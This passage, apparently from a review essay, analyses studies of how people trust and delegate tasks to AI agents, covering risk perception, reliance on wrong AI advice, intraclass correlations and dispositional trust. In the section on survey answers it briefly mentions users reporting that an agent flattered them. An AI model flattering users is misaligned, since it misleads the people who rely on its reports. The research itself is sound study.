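Participants also rated the risk of each task as they went along. Those who saw more risk in a task tended to trust both the plan (r = −.29) and the execution (r = −.16) less. They also tended to be less confident about the planning, and this correlation was the strongest of the three (r = −.53). These results appear to support the idea that people respond to risk.

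But average trust was no lower for the three high-risk tasks than for the others, although it should have been if riskier tasks had made everybody warier. The correlation probably reflects differences in how much risk people saw in the same task. The tasks with worse plans were mostly the high-risk ones in this experiment, yet people perceived them as only slightly riskier (r = −.14 between perceived risk and plan quality).

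The next table shows how four participant characteristics correlated with their perceived risk and trust, averaged over the six tasks. Propensity to trust is another name for dispositional trust.

| Characteristic | Trust in the agent | Perceived risk | Calibrated trust in plans | Calibrated trust in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with language models | .38 | −.19 | .05 (not significant) | −.12 (not significant) |
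| Experience with automatic assistants | .28 | −.18 | .05 (not significant) | −.20 |
| Familiarity with such systems | .36 | −.24 | .06 (not significant) | −.03 (not significant) |
| Propensity to trust | .70 | −.36 | .04 (not significant) | −.17 |

People with a high propensity to trust saw somewhat less risk in the same six tasks and were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had carried them out correctly. Participants completed the propensity scale after the tasks, so a frustrating session with the agent could have both lowered their propensity score and raised their perceived risk. A better test would measure propensity before the tasks.

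Perceived risk is therefore partly a personal difference, which complicates the contrast between the two accounts of delegation. Take the invented administrators from earlier, Ana, who delegates 90% of everything, and Ben, who delegates 10%. Suppose Ben thinks every task is dangerous and Ana thinks none is. A researcher who asked both about risk would find that higher perceived risk goes with less delegation, even though neither treats deletions differently from reads. To show that people delegate by risk, researchers have to compare how much each person delegates the tasks they find riskier and the tasks they find safer.

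People who saw more risk in a task were not better at judging when to trust the agent either. Perceived risk did not correlate with calibrated trust in the execution (r = .000) and had a slight negative correlation with calibrated trust in the plans (r = −.10). The negative correlation may only reflect the experiment's design, because the riskier tasks had the flawed plans, which most people misjudged. He and colleagues still argue that awareness of risk is important for calibrating trust, which may be true, but their experiment provides no evidence for it.

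### Larger losses and reliance on wrong advice

Unlike these studies, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) changed the size of the loss while keeping the task the same. In this experiment on AI advice, participants judged from pictures whether invented creatures made of blocks had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with recommendations from an AI, which was wrong about 12 of them. The analysis covered 52 people.

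Participants in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild, and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. Those in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, saw an on-screen warning, and stood to lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

When the stakes were higher, people took longer over each decision if they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and followed its wrong recommendations more often. The effect was small to medium. Johnson, who had expected higher stakes to make people more critical of the AI, suggests that the pictures left them unsure of their own judgment, so they deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps also to share the responsibility.

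Deferring to the AI was a poor way to protect the bonus. Someone who followed it on all 40 pictures would have scored 70%, too low to keep any of the £4.50 but high enough to keep part of the £1.50.

Johnson also reports that the longer participants in the high-stakes group took to decide, the more they deferred to wrong advice. The published estimates support only a weaker claim, that extra time seems not to have helped this group. In the low-stakes group, participants were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed if they took longer to decide. This benefit disappeared in the high-stakes group, since the odds ratios for time (3.09) and for its interaction with high stakes (0.32) multiply to about 1.

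It is also unclear how much the experiment raised the stakes in participants' minds. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly. The groups still behaved differently, but the harder accuracy target could have caused this just as easily as the larger loss.

The experiment measured reliance on advice, and delegating an action may work differently. Still, its result casts doubt on whether a larger loss necessarily reduces delegation, especially among users who trust the agent more than themselves.

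### Why answers may follow risk more closely than behavior

In surveys, people say they would delegate less in sensitive areas such as mental health. In the website experiment, deletions involved more chat turns than updates, but the difference was not significant. There are good reasons to expect that people's survey answers follow risk more closely than their behavior does, but this is still a guess. The studies differ in their participants, tasks and measures, and none of them compared what people said with what the same people did on the same tasks.

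Survey questions can remind people of dangers they would otherwise overlook. Mittal and colleagues first asked their 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 came up with a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned an agent that had flattered them, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this said it had happened to them. If experienced users forget most failures until someone describes them, they are unlikely to think of them while tidying up a list of accounts. The students in *Assistant or Actor?*, by contrast, had to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task after it ended, which may have made them more cautious when rating later tasks.

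People may also take a danger more seriously when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. The gap can arise simply because many people never encounter a rare event. If an agent deletes the wrong record once in 200 attempts, a user who has delegated 50 deletions has about a 78% chance of never having seen it happen. A survey that describes the mistake makes it vivid to every respondent, including those who have never seen it.

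Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it, by 0.60 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

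This does not prove that experience makes people less cautious, because Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users of agents and so missed anyone who had given up on them after a disaster. The participants may also have had milder versions of the failures they read about. In contrast, older research cited by Wheeler and colleagues found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. To settle this, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a failure.

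Effort probably matters too. A survey respondent can refuse to delegate without doing any extra work, but a real user who refuses has to find the record and click through the dialogs herself. Wheeler and colleagues warn that people's stated preferences may change once they experience the errors, benefits and inconveniences of a real agent.

Finally, people may respond to risk by still delegating an action but wanting the agent to ask first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the five tasks differed more in how much students wanted the agent to ask first than in how much they trusted it. One student had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review the message. Counting delegated actions would miss this student's caution. The caution also would not have prevented a bad email, because the agent never paused for the student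 to read it.

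## What it means that half the variance lies between people

Dizon and colleagues concluded that delegation reflects the user more than the task, and their main evidence is an ICC of .50 for chat turns. The ICC is the share of variance that lies between people, so it depends on how much people differ and on everything else that makes the numbers vary, including which tasks the researchers chose. It does not mean that half of each decision comes from the user's personality, or that people ignore risk.

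### The calculation in a small example

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. When several people each do several tasks, the variance has two parts. The person variance measures how far people's own averages lie from the overall mean, and the residual variance measures how far each person's results scatter around her own average. The ICC is the first part divided by the total:

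ICC = person variance / (person variance + residual variance)

Biologists call the share of variance that lies between individuals "repeatability". Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues explain in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that it ranges from 0, when individuals don't differ consistently, to 1, when each individual always does the same thing but individuals differ from one another.

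The table shows invented numbers of chat turns for four people on four tasks.

| Person | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| David | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The overall mean is 3. Each person's average is one turn above or below it, so the person variance is 1. Each result is one turn above or below that person's own average, so the residual variance is also 1. The ICC is therefore 1 / (1 + 1) = .50. (A proper estimate would be about .43, because an average over only four tasks is partly luck.)

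The ICC is also the expected correlation between the same person's results on two different tasks, as Leckie, Browne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variance partitioning in multilevel models for count data*. A correlation of .50 means that one result accounts for only a quarter of the variance in another, so watching Ana do a single task is a poor guide to what she will do on the next one. Her average over many tasks is a much better guide.

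### The same calculation for chat turns

Participants in the website experiment averaged about 0.35 chat turns per task. The Poisson mixed model gives each participant a personal rate, the number of turns expected per task, and treats the actual counts as random scatter around it. The model measures differences between these rates on a logarithmic scale, so doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 turns is as big a step as doubling from 0.4 to 0.8.

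The model estimates the person variance on this scale but gives no residual variance to compare it with, because the amount of scatter in a Poisson count follows from the rate. Researchers therefore need a formula to express the scatter on the log scale. The standard source is Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*. One of their formulas is:

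residual variance = ln(1 + 1 / mean count)

At 0.35 turns per task, the residual variance is ln(1 + 1/0.35) = 1.35. An ICC of .50 means that the person variance equals the residual variance, so it is also 1.35, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.16. Because this is on a log scale, a participant one standard deviation above the middle uses the chat about 3.2 times (e^1.16) as much as the participant in the middle. Over the 16 tasks, that would be roughly nine turns for the heavier user and three for the participant in the middle, while someone one standard deviation below the middle would use about one.

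By comparison, deletions drew 1.54 times as many turns as updates. On the log scale, the published averages for the four operations have a variance of only about 0.03. Even if these figures are somewhat off, people clearly differed much more than the operations did.

Dizon and colleagues do not state their formula, so the 3.2 is only an illustration. The choice makes a big difference here because the three formulas that Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth give produce similar results when the mean count is above 2, but not when it is 0.35.

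| Formula for the residual | Residual variance | Chat use one standard deviation above the middle | Turns by the middle participant over 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + 1/mean) | 1.35 | 3.2 times the middle | 2.9 |
| 1/mean | 2.86 | 5.4 times the middle | 1.3 |
| Trigamma function of the mean | 9.24 | 21 times the middle | 0.06 |

The first formula is a reasonable guess. It is the default in a widely available R tool, according to R Documentation's *Get variance components from random effects models*. Leckie and colleagues discuss an exact formula for Poisson counts, which also gives a person variance of 1.35 when the ICC is .50. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth recommend the trigamma function where possible, but here it would imply that the typical participant sent about one message every 290 tasks, which seems too extreme.

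The ICC of .50 may also be too high, because a Poisson model assumes that, apart from the differences it includes, counts vary only by chance, and real counts often vary more than that. For example, a user who has to clear up a misunderstanding might send five messages on one task and none on the next three.

Leckie and colleagues show how much ignoring extra scatter can distort the result, using the school absences of 66,955 London students. With a Poisson model, 47% of the variance lay between schools. With a negative binomial model, which allows for extra scatter, the share fell to 8%. The fall would be smaller for chat turns because the counts are low. With as much extra scatter as in the school data, an ICC of .50 would become about .31.

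Dizon and colleagues used negative binomial models for clicks, scrolls and page navigations, but a Poisson model for chat turns. They do not report whether the chat turns varied more than a Poisson model allows. If the chat turns did vary more, less than half of the variance lies between people.

### How the choice of tasks changes the share

If everyone in the invented table had used one more turn on tasks A and B and one fewer on tasks C and D, each person's average would be the same, and the person variance would still be 1. But the differences between tasks would raise the total variance from 2 to 3. The person share would fall from a half to a third, although people would differ from each other as much as before.

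The same thing can happen with chat turns. If the tasks had a variance of 1.35 on the log scale, equal to the person variance, the person share would be 1.35 / (1.35 + 1.35 + 1.35), or one third. A task one standard deviation above the middle would then draw 3.2 times as many turns as a task in the middle. Differences that large may be unlikely among 16 small jobs on a practice website, but they are easier to imagine if the tasks range from listing blog posts to deleting a company's customer records.

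*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about testing AI agents. In that setting, the ICC is the share of variance between tasks when an agent attempts each task several times. It depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the agent is.

Analysts can also remove the differences between tasks before calculating the ICC, which would bring it back to .50 in the altered table. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues warn that standard software usually leaves out the variance due to predictors such as the type of task, often without the researcher deciding on it. A reported ICC of .50 could therefore come from tasks that were nearly alike or from tasks that differed greatly. For the four operations in the website experiment, this hardly matters, since a variance of 0.03 would barely change the total. But Dizon and colleagues describe no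 term for the 16 individual tasks, so their ICC compares differences between people with the scatter that the Poisson formula assumes, not with differences between tasks.

The share also depends on what the researchers measure. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), participants rated messages written by a language model. The ICC was .82 for how scared the messages made them feel, but only .23 for how empathetic they found them. The person variances are also hard to compare between studies. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* reports one of 19.08, but on a different scale from the 1.35 above.

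### Consistent for one session

The chain of 16 tasks lasted around 13 minutes, at an average of about 50 seconds per task. A participant who was tired, in a hurry or curious about the assistant probably stayed that way throughout. The ICC counts the effects of such states as differences between people, even if the same student would have behaved differently a week later.

Research on animals suggests that timing matters. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined many studies that had observed the same animals more than once, and found that behavior was more repeatable when the interval between observations was short. One likely reason is that an animal observed twice within a short time is about as hungry both times and in much the same surroundings. The average repeatability in such research is about .37, according to Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues,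 so .50 within a quarter of an hour is not remarkable.

People may be no less consistent outside the laboratory. Bell and colleagues expected animals to be less consistent in the field, where conditions change more, but found that they were more consistent there. Users of a real application may settle into firm habits that they have no time to form in a short experiment.

People's descriptions of themselves can be quite stable. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a questionnaire about dependency on generative AI had an ICC of .87 when people answered it twice. But a person can give the same answers each time and still vary a lot in what they delegate to an agent.

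Because the experiment counted chat turns, differences in writing style also add to the person variance. Two students could delegate the same four tasks and use different numbers of turns. One writes a complete request each time and uses four turns. The other uses three turns per task, or 12 in total, by writing "I need to delete a post", then giving the title, then asking whether it worked. The difference between them is almost as large as the one-standard-deviation gap calculated above.

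Early luck can have a similar effect. If the assistant misunderstands a student's first request, she may do the remaining tasks by hand, while a student whose first request works may keep using it, even if both began with the same attitudes. Because each student's early experience affects many of her later tasks, chance can look like a stable difference between them.

### Opposite responses to risk

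An average that stays flat as risk rises can hide people who respond strongly to risk. Bolger, Zee and colleagues, in *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, criticize experimental psychology for ignoring differences in how people respond to an experiment or treating them as uninteresting error. To capture such differences, a model can give each person two numbers of her own:

delegation = personal baseline + personal risk slope × risk

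A person's baseline is how much she delegates overall, and her risk slope is how much her delegation changes as risk increases. If risk is coded as −0.5 for reads and +0.5 for deletions, the slope is her delegation of deletions minus her delegation of reads. In this invented group, two users distrust the agent with deletions and two distrust themselves.

| User | Baseline | Risk slope | Reads delegated | Deletions delegated |
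|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user who fears the agent's mistakes | 70% | −40 points | 90% | 50% |
| Light user who fears the agent's mistakes | 30% | −40 points | 50% | 10% |
| Heavy user who fears her own mistakes | 70% | +40 points | 50% | 90% |
| Light user who fears her own mistakes | 30% | +40 points | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

On average, the group delegates deletions exactly as often as reads. The variance between people is 400 and the total variance is 800, so the ICC is .50. The group would therefore reproduce the website experiment's two main results, which were no clear effect of operation and half the variance lying between people. It would do so even though every member changes her delegation by 40 percentage points in response to risk.

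Two opposite groups are unlikely to have cancelled out so closely, and the published data don't show that they did. Partial cancellation is more plausible. Perhaps most participants ignored risk, some avoided delegating deletions and a few preferred to delegate them.

Real experiments find a wide spread of responses. In *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026) analyzed how quickly 59 people accepted positive and negative words as descriptions of themselves. On average, people were about 15% faster with the positive words, but the model's best estimate was that 90% of people fall between 30% faster and 4% slower. Some people therefore show no effect or a slightly reversed one, even though the average effect is clear.

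Researchers usually look for such differences by fitting the model with and without personal slopes and checking whether the slopes improve the fit. UNC DEPENd Lab's *Important messages from Bolger et al., 2019* works through this test on the same word data and finds a clear improvement. Dizon and colleagues describe a model with personal baselines only. It assumes that the type of operation changes everyone's chat use by the same proportion, so it could not have detected people responding in opposite directions. Any such responses would have ended up in the unexplained variation.

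*Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs* explains that leaving out personal slopes can also make an average effect look more certain than it is. The published p-value of .086 for the type of operation may therefore be too low, which would make the evidence for an average difference between operations even weaker than it looks.

Dizon and colleagues could add a separate slope for each person to their model, but they may not have enough data to estimate these slopes. The average participant used about 1.2 chat turns on the three deletions combined, so one extra message would nearly double that person's apparent willingness to delegate them. Johnson's experiment on AI advice cannot be used to estimate them because it put 24 people in a low-stakes group and 28 in a high-stakes group, so nobody made decisions at both levels.

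### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers have to observe the same people on several occasions to tell a lasting tendency from a passing state. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* gave people 24 tests of mental ability twice and divided the variance into a stable trait, the particular task, the person's state at the time and measurement error. A study of delegation could follow the same plan, with sessions one or two weeks apart, the intervals at which *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested a questionnaire about AI use. The agent should stay the same throughout, since an update could change how much everyone delegates.

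The tasks should differ widely in risk, even within the same type of operation. Each operation could have a harmless and a harmful version, such as deleting an empty test account and deleting an account that holds a colleague's only copy of her work. Each person should get several tasks of each kind, in a different random order, so that the analysis could treat them as a sample from all the tasks an administrator might face. The system should record whether the person or the agent completed each action, because chat turns are too ambiguous.

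Mistakes also need to have consequences for the participants. Researchers can hardly let an agent destroy people's real files, but participants could build their own website over several sessions and have to redo anything the agent wrongly deletes. Deducting part of their payment for mistakes would be simpler, though it may not feel much like losing their own work.

Finally, before participants see the agent, they should fill in the trust questionnaire that Dizon and colleagues recommend. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is a partial example. It recorded a choice between the person and the AI on every trial and used questionnaires on trust and other stable differences between people, but it measured reliance rather than delegation to an agent that acts.

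The results of such a study would distinguish several explanations:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People keep similar delegation rates in every session, and the trust questionnaire predicts them | A stable trait, probably dispositional trust |
| People keep similar rates, but the questionnaire does not predict them | Another lasting difference, such as typing speed or habit |
| People's rates change a lot from one session to the next | Mood, tiredness or recent luck with the agent |
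| Most people delegate fewer of the harmful tasks | Risk-calibrated delegation |
| The average is flat, but personal risk slopes differ widely | Opposite responses to risk |

Several of these could be true at once. The website experiment collected about six chat turns from each of 50 people, which is far too little data to estimate baselines, risk slopes and changes between sessions together.

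## Personal traits, momentary trust and experience as explanations

Dizon and colleagues suspect that some students used the website's assistant more than others because they trust machines more in general. They did not measure this trust, and other differences could explain the pattern. A student might know more about AI, doubt her own skill, enjoy working things out for herself or have had a bad experience with an assistant on earlier coursework. Other experiments have measured some of these differences alongside people's choices. General trust in machines predicts what people say about a system better than how much they use it.

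### Trust before and after using a machine

The idea that people bring a general level of trust to any machine is older than LLM agents. Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, distinguished this dispositional trust from history-based trust, which a person develops by using a particular machine. In their study, students looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage and could use an automatic screener. If the screener misses a gun, a student has good reason to trust it less, but her view of machines in general may hardly change.

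Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. According to *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, which applies this division to people who run power grids, situational trust depends on the current circumstances. Learned trust is the user's evaluation of a system, based on past experience and the current interaction.

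An administrator might refuse to delegate a deletion for any of these reasons, and each would probably last for a different length of time.

| Layer of trust | Why she might not delegate the deletion | When this might change |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | She distrusts machines in general | Slowly, if at all |
| Situational | Two accounts have the same name and she is tired | With the next task or the next day |
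| Learned | The assistant misread one of her requests last week | After enough good results |

In a single short session, any of the three could make her look like a light user.

### A trust questionnaire before the first task

Biswas and colleagues measured dispositional trust in 240 American adults before they saw the AI. The participants then got ten questions in each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them.

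Participants apparently had to choose whether to accept the AI's answer before seeing it. This makes the experiment closer to delegation than the abstract's phrase "accepting the AI's output" suggests. But the AI only supplied answers, and participants could lose at most a bonus of up to £3.

People with more dispositional trust started a task more confident that the AI would be right, and they were more likely to let it answer. Each extra point on the five-point trust scale went with an initial estimate of the AI's chance of being right that was 8.4 percentage points higher, and with about 34% higher odds of letting it answer. For example, if people at one point on the scale let the AI answer half the questions, people one point higher would let it answer about 57%.

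This second effect only just reached statistical significance (p ≈ .04). It may also be a slight underestimate, because Biswas and colleagues compared people who currently had the same belief in the AI's accuracy. That comparison leaves out any influence dispositional trust has by raising that belief. Judging by their other estimates, the higher starting belief would add roughly another 16% to the odds at the beginning of a task.

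Neither AI literacy (a person's knowledge and skill in dealing with AI) nor need for cognition (how much a person likes to think hard) made a reliable difference to these choices. People with higher AI literacy started with slightly higher expectations, by 2.3 percentage points per scale point, but they were not significantly more or less likely to let the AI answer.

The next table converts the published estimates into changes in the odds, assuming that the analysis of choices used the same five-point trust scale as the analysis of beliefs.

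| Difference between two choices | Odds of letting the AI answer |
|---|---|
| One more point of dispositional trust | 1.34 times as high |
| Ten more points of belief in the AI's accuracy | 1.19 times as high |
| Ten more points of confidence in oneself | 0.86 times as high |
| Travel planning instead of grammar | 2.2 times as high |
| Questions about pictures instead of grammar | 3.2 times as high |

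Switching from grammar to pictures changed the odds about as much as moving from the bottom of the trust scale to the top, so in this experiment the task mattered a great deal and dispositional trust mattered somewhat. Risk probably doesn't explain the effect of the task. The AI was right 90% of the time on pictures, 60% on travel and 30% on grammar, and many people may have felt they could judge a sentence without help.

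These figures also make it doubtful that dispositional trust explains most of the differences in the website experiment. By the rough calculation given earlier, a fairly heavy user in that experiment sent about 3.2 times as many messages as the median participant. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, two people would have to be at opposite ends of the trust scale to differ that much. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and dispositional trust could matter more when an agent acts. But if its effect is similarly modest in the website experiment, other differences between the students must account for most of the gap.

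### How beliefs about the AI change

A person's current belief in the AI depends on her experience with it as well as on her disposition. After every question, participants in the same experiment saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For a series of right and wrong answers, the rule gives:

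change in belief = (result − current belief) / (stickiness + number of results so far)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stickiness measures how firmly a person holds her starting belief, as a number of imaginary earlier results. To estimate it, the researchers asked each participant at the start of a task what she would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer.

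Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and her stickiness is 9. If its first answer is wrong, her belief is predicted to change by (0 − 0.70) / (9 + 1) = −0.07, to 63%. Participants' beliefs moved in the predicted direction but by only 0.52 of the predicted amount, which would leave her at about 66%. The prediction was based on participants' own statements about how they would react, so they changed their minds less than they had expected to.

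When users revise their beliefs slowly, two who start with very different levels of trust need many shared experiences before their beliefs converge. A short experiment may end long before then, and the gap would look like a stable trait even if a month of use would close it.

People also appeared to carry beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that people form a general impression of an AI. They regard carrying beliefs over in this way as irrational, which seems too strict. An AI that plans a trip badly may well be worse than expected at other tasks too, so its performance on one task is at least weak evidence about the next.

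Some of the apparent carry-over could come from lasting differences between people. An optimist will rate the AI highly at the end of the first task and again at the start of the second, even if she learned nothing in between. In a comparison of each person only with herself, the 3-point carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. But this comparison uses only two changes of task per person, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

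The order of the tasks is a better test of whether experience carries over, because the researchers randomized it and set the AI's accuracy on each task. They estimated that people who had just seen the AI get 90% of answers right started the next task with beliefs roughly 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right. Experience therefore seems to carry over, but even the largest contrast in the experiment shifted starting beliefs by less than the 8.4 points associated with a one-point difference in dispositional trust.

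### Trusting a system and using it

In several other experiments, dispositional trust predicted people's opinions of a system but not their behavior. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators in a computer simulation. Each aviator managed four tasks at once during four runs of about five minutes, and could switch on automation for any task. The system sometimes prompted aviators to use the automation, but the researchers counted it as delegation only when an aviator switched it on without a prompt.

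Aviators who had reported more dispositional trust beforehand also reported more trust in the system after each run. The type of task predicted delegation, but neither dispositional trust (p = .738) nor trust after the run (p = .990) did.

| Task in the simulation | Cases in which aviators delegated |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
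| Monitoring the system | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Ranes and colleagues point out that managing resources and tracking a target demand continuous attention, so handing them over frees a busy aviator for other tasks. This explanation concerns effort rather than risk. The aviators did not seem to respond to the chance of a mistake, since they used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90%.

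The result on dispositional trust is weak because the experiment had only 17 aviators. With a sample that small, an ordinary correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed an effect of the size that Biswas and colleagues found. The simulation also used conventional automation, which takes over a continuing job such as tracking, and deciding to use it is different from asking an agent to delete one account.

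*Can I get a second opinion?*, a thesis about a medical screening task, similarly reports that users' characteristics predicted their attitudes of trust but did not significantly predict whether they used the automation. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, people with a higher propensity to trust machines had higher average trust in the system. Trust fell during the experiment, but propensity made no difference to how much it fell. *More Than a Feeling*, on trust in a service robot, cites earlier research in which people with higher dispositional trust also trusted a particular system more, both at first and after some use.

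One trust questionnaire can be expected to predict another, because the questions are similar and people who tend to tick "strongly agree" will do so on both. In the experiment by He and colleagues, for example, dispositional trust correlated at .70 with trust in the agent. Whether people choose to use a system also depends on how busy they are, how tedious the task is and whether they can do it themselves.

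These results are consistent with dispositional trust having a small effect on behavior. An experiment with 240 people making 30 choices each could detect such an effect, but one with 17 people would usually miss it.

### Lasting differences and momentary trust together

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, by Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, distinguishes a person's usual level of trust from their trust on one occasion. The 56 participants were students at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. The student then saw a response that the website attributed to an AI. Some groups saw real AI responses, some saw AI responses with deliberate errors added, and others unknowingly saw the correct answers.

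After each response, the student rated her trust in the system from 0 to 4. She then said what she would do if she needed a summary of a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it and check the result independently, or delegate fully. Across the 392 trials, students chose to use the AI and check the result 58.7% of the time, to reject its help 29.1% of the time and to delegate fully 12.2% of the time. The table shows these choices by trust rating.

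| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Students almost never wanted to delegate fully when their trust was low. But even at the highest trust rating, most said they would check the result. A researcher who knew only the trust ratings would greatly overestimate how many of these students were ready to delegate fully.

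The table mixes differences between students with changes in each student's trust, because trusting students contribute more of the high ratings. To separate the two, Chiatti and colleagues compared each rating with that student's average. When trust was one point above the student's average, the odds of choosing more delegation were about 15 times as high (95% interval 7 to 31). This would raise a student's chance of choosing full delegation from 10% to about 62%.

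The students also differed greatly from one another. The model's person variance was 19.08. Models of this type use a residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the formula from the previous section gives:

ICC = 19.08 / (19.08 + 3.29) ≈ .85

This ICC is much higher than the .50 in the website experiment, although the two figures come from different scales and different kinds of choice. The students differed greatly from one another, but their choices also changed strongly from one video to the next, along with their trust, so a high ICC can occur together with a strong response to the occasion.

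Two imaginary students show how this works:

| Student | After an unconvincing response | After a convincing response |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Reject | Use and verify |
| Trusting | Use and verify | Delegate fully |

Both students move up one step when the AI does well, and the trusting student is always one step ahead. Someone who looked only at the difference between them would miss that both react to how well the AI does.

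The .85 also goes against a simple explanation by trust. The model already accounted for each student's average trust, so the person variance describes differences among students who trusted the system equally. Perhaps some of them check everything on principle, or because a teacher taught them to.

All of these estimates are probably too large. Each student made only seven choices among three options, and some may have chosen the same option nearly every time. The data show that these students rarely change their minds but not how close they are to doing so, so the model can place them extremely far from the others. The model also estimates that one extra point of average trust multiplied the odds by 80, and that showing an editable diagram of the video's events multiplied them by 81, with an interval from 21 to 313. It is hard to believe that a diagram has so large an effect, and Chiatti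 and colleagues treat that result as exploratory and highly uncertain because the groups were small and uneven. The exact ICC should be treated with the same caution, but the raw counts clearly show the link between trust and choice.

The students stated intentions and did not delegate anything. Saying "I would check it" takes no effort, whereas checking a real summary means watching the video. The students also chose right after rating their trust, which may have encouraged them to make the two match. The researchers did not set the students' trust directly, so some other feature of a response could have affected both the rating and the choice.

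The experiment also does not show that people respond to risk, because all seven tasks were of the same kind and a mistake in any of them would have done no harm. The students' choices varied with how much they trusted the AI on a particular video, and that trust concerns how likely a mistake is rather than how much harm it would do.

The odds of a stronger choice also rose by about 22% with each successive video (95% interval 2% to 45%), or by a factor of about 3.3 from the first video to the seventh. The estimate hardly changed when Chiatti and colleagues accounted for which video each student was watching. Students' trust did not rise similarly. The students may have grown more comfortable with the AI's help or tired of the task, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

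This rise somewhat supports the suspicion that the fixed order of tasks in the website experiment, rather than their risk, caused part of the difference between operations.

### Skill, habit and a lost knight

People's self-confidence affects delegation separately from their trust in the AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who were more confident they could do a task were less likely to let the AI answer, once their belief in the AI was held constant. This supports the earlier point about administrators who fear their own mistakes.

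Chess players expressed a similar preference in Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. Twenty-one members of a chess club each played a game with an AI partner. On every turn, players could either choose which type of piece to move and let the AI make the move, or make the move themselves after the AI chose the type of piece. Many players felt that choosing the type of piece gave them more control.

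Before the game, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather choose the piece if their partner was weaker than them or about equal, and 14 preferred to let a stronger partner choose. The players' ratings ranged from 400, a beginner's level, to 2200, while the AI always played at 1500. The AI was therefore stronger than some players and much weaker than others, although nobody had told them how good it was.

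During the games, players kept their previous role on 762 of 1,167 moves, or 65%. Habit could explain this, but a steady preference could produce a similar figure. A player who picks one role 75% of the time, deciding afresh on every turn, will keep the same role on 62.5% of turns by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). The board situation also changes gradually, so a good reason for choosing a role often still holds on the next move.

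To test whether delegating becomes a habit, researchers could randomly assign people's first few choices and then let them decide freely. If those who had to delegate at first later delegated more than the others, the early delegation would have influenced their later choices. The researchers would still have to rule out that this group had simply learned that the agent worked well.

The interviews with the chess players show how quickly one experience can change behavior. One player lost a knight because of an early move by the AI, and then began choosing pieces to limit the mistakes the AI could make. Another grew more confident during the game because the AI's moves matched the player's own intentions. Both had the same AI partner at the same strength. If Nargund and colleagues had given these two players a questionnaire only at the end, the difference in their trust could have looked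 like a difference in personality.

Players also reacted in opposite ways to time pressure and to doubts about the AI's ability. When time was short, one player let the AI choose the piece to avoid thinking about what the AI would do with it, while another chose the piece and let the AI make the move because that was faster. Some players restricted the AI when they doubted its ability, but one kept relying on it in case it had seen further ahead. These are individual remarks from a small group.

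### Whether the differences last

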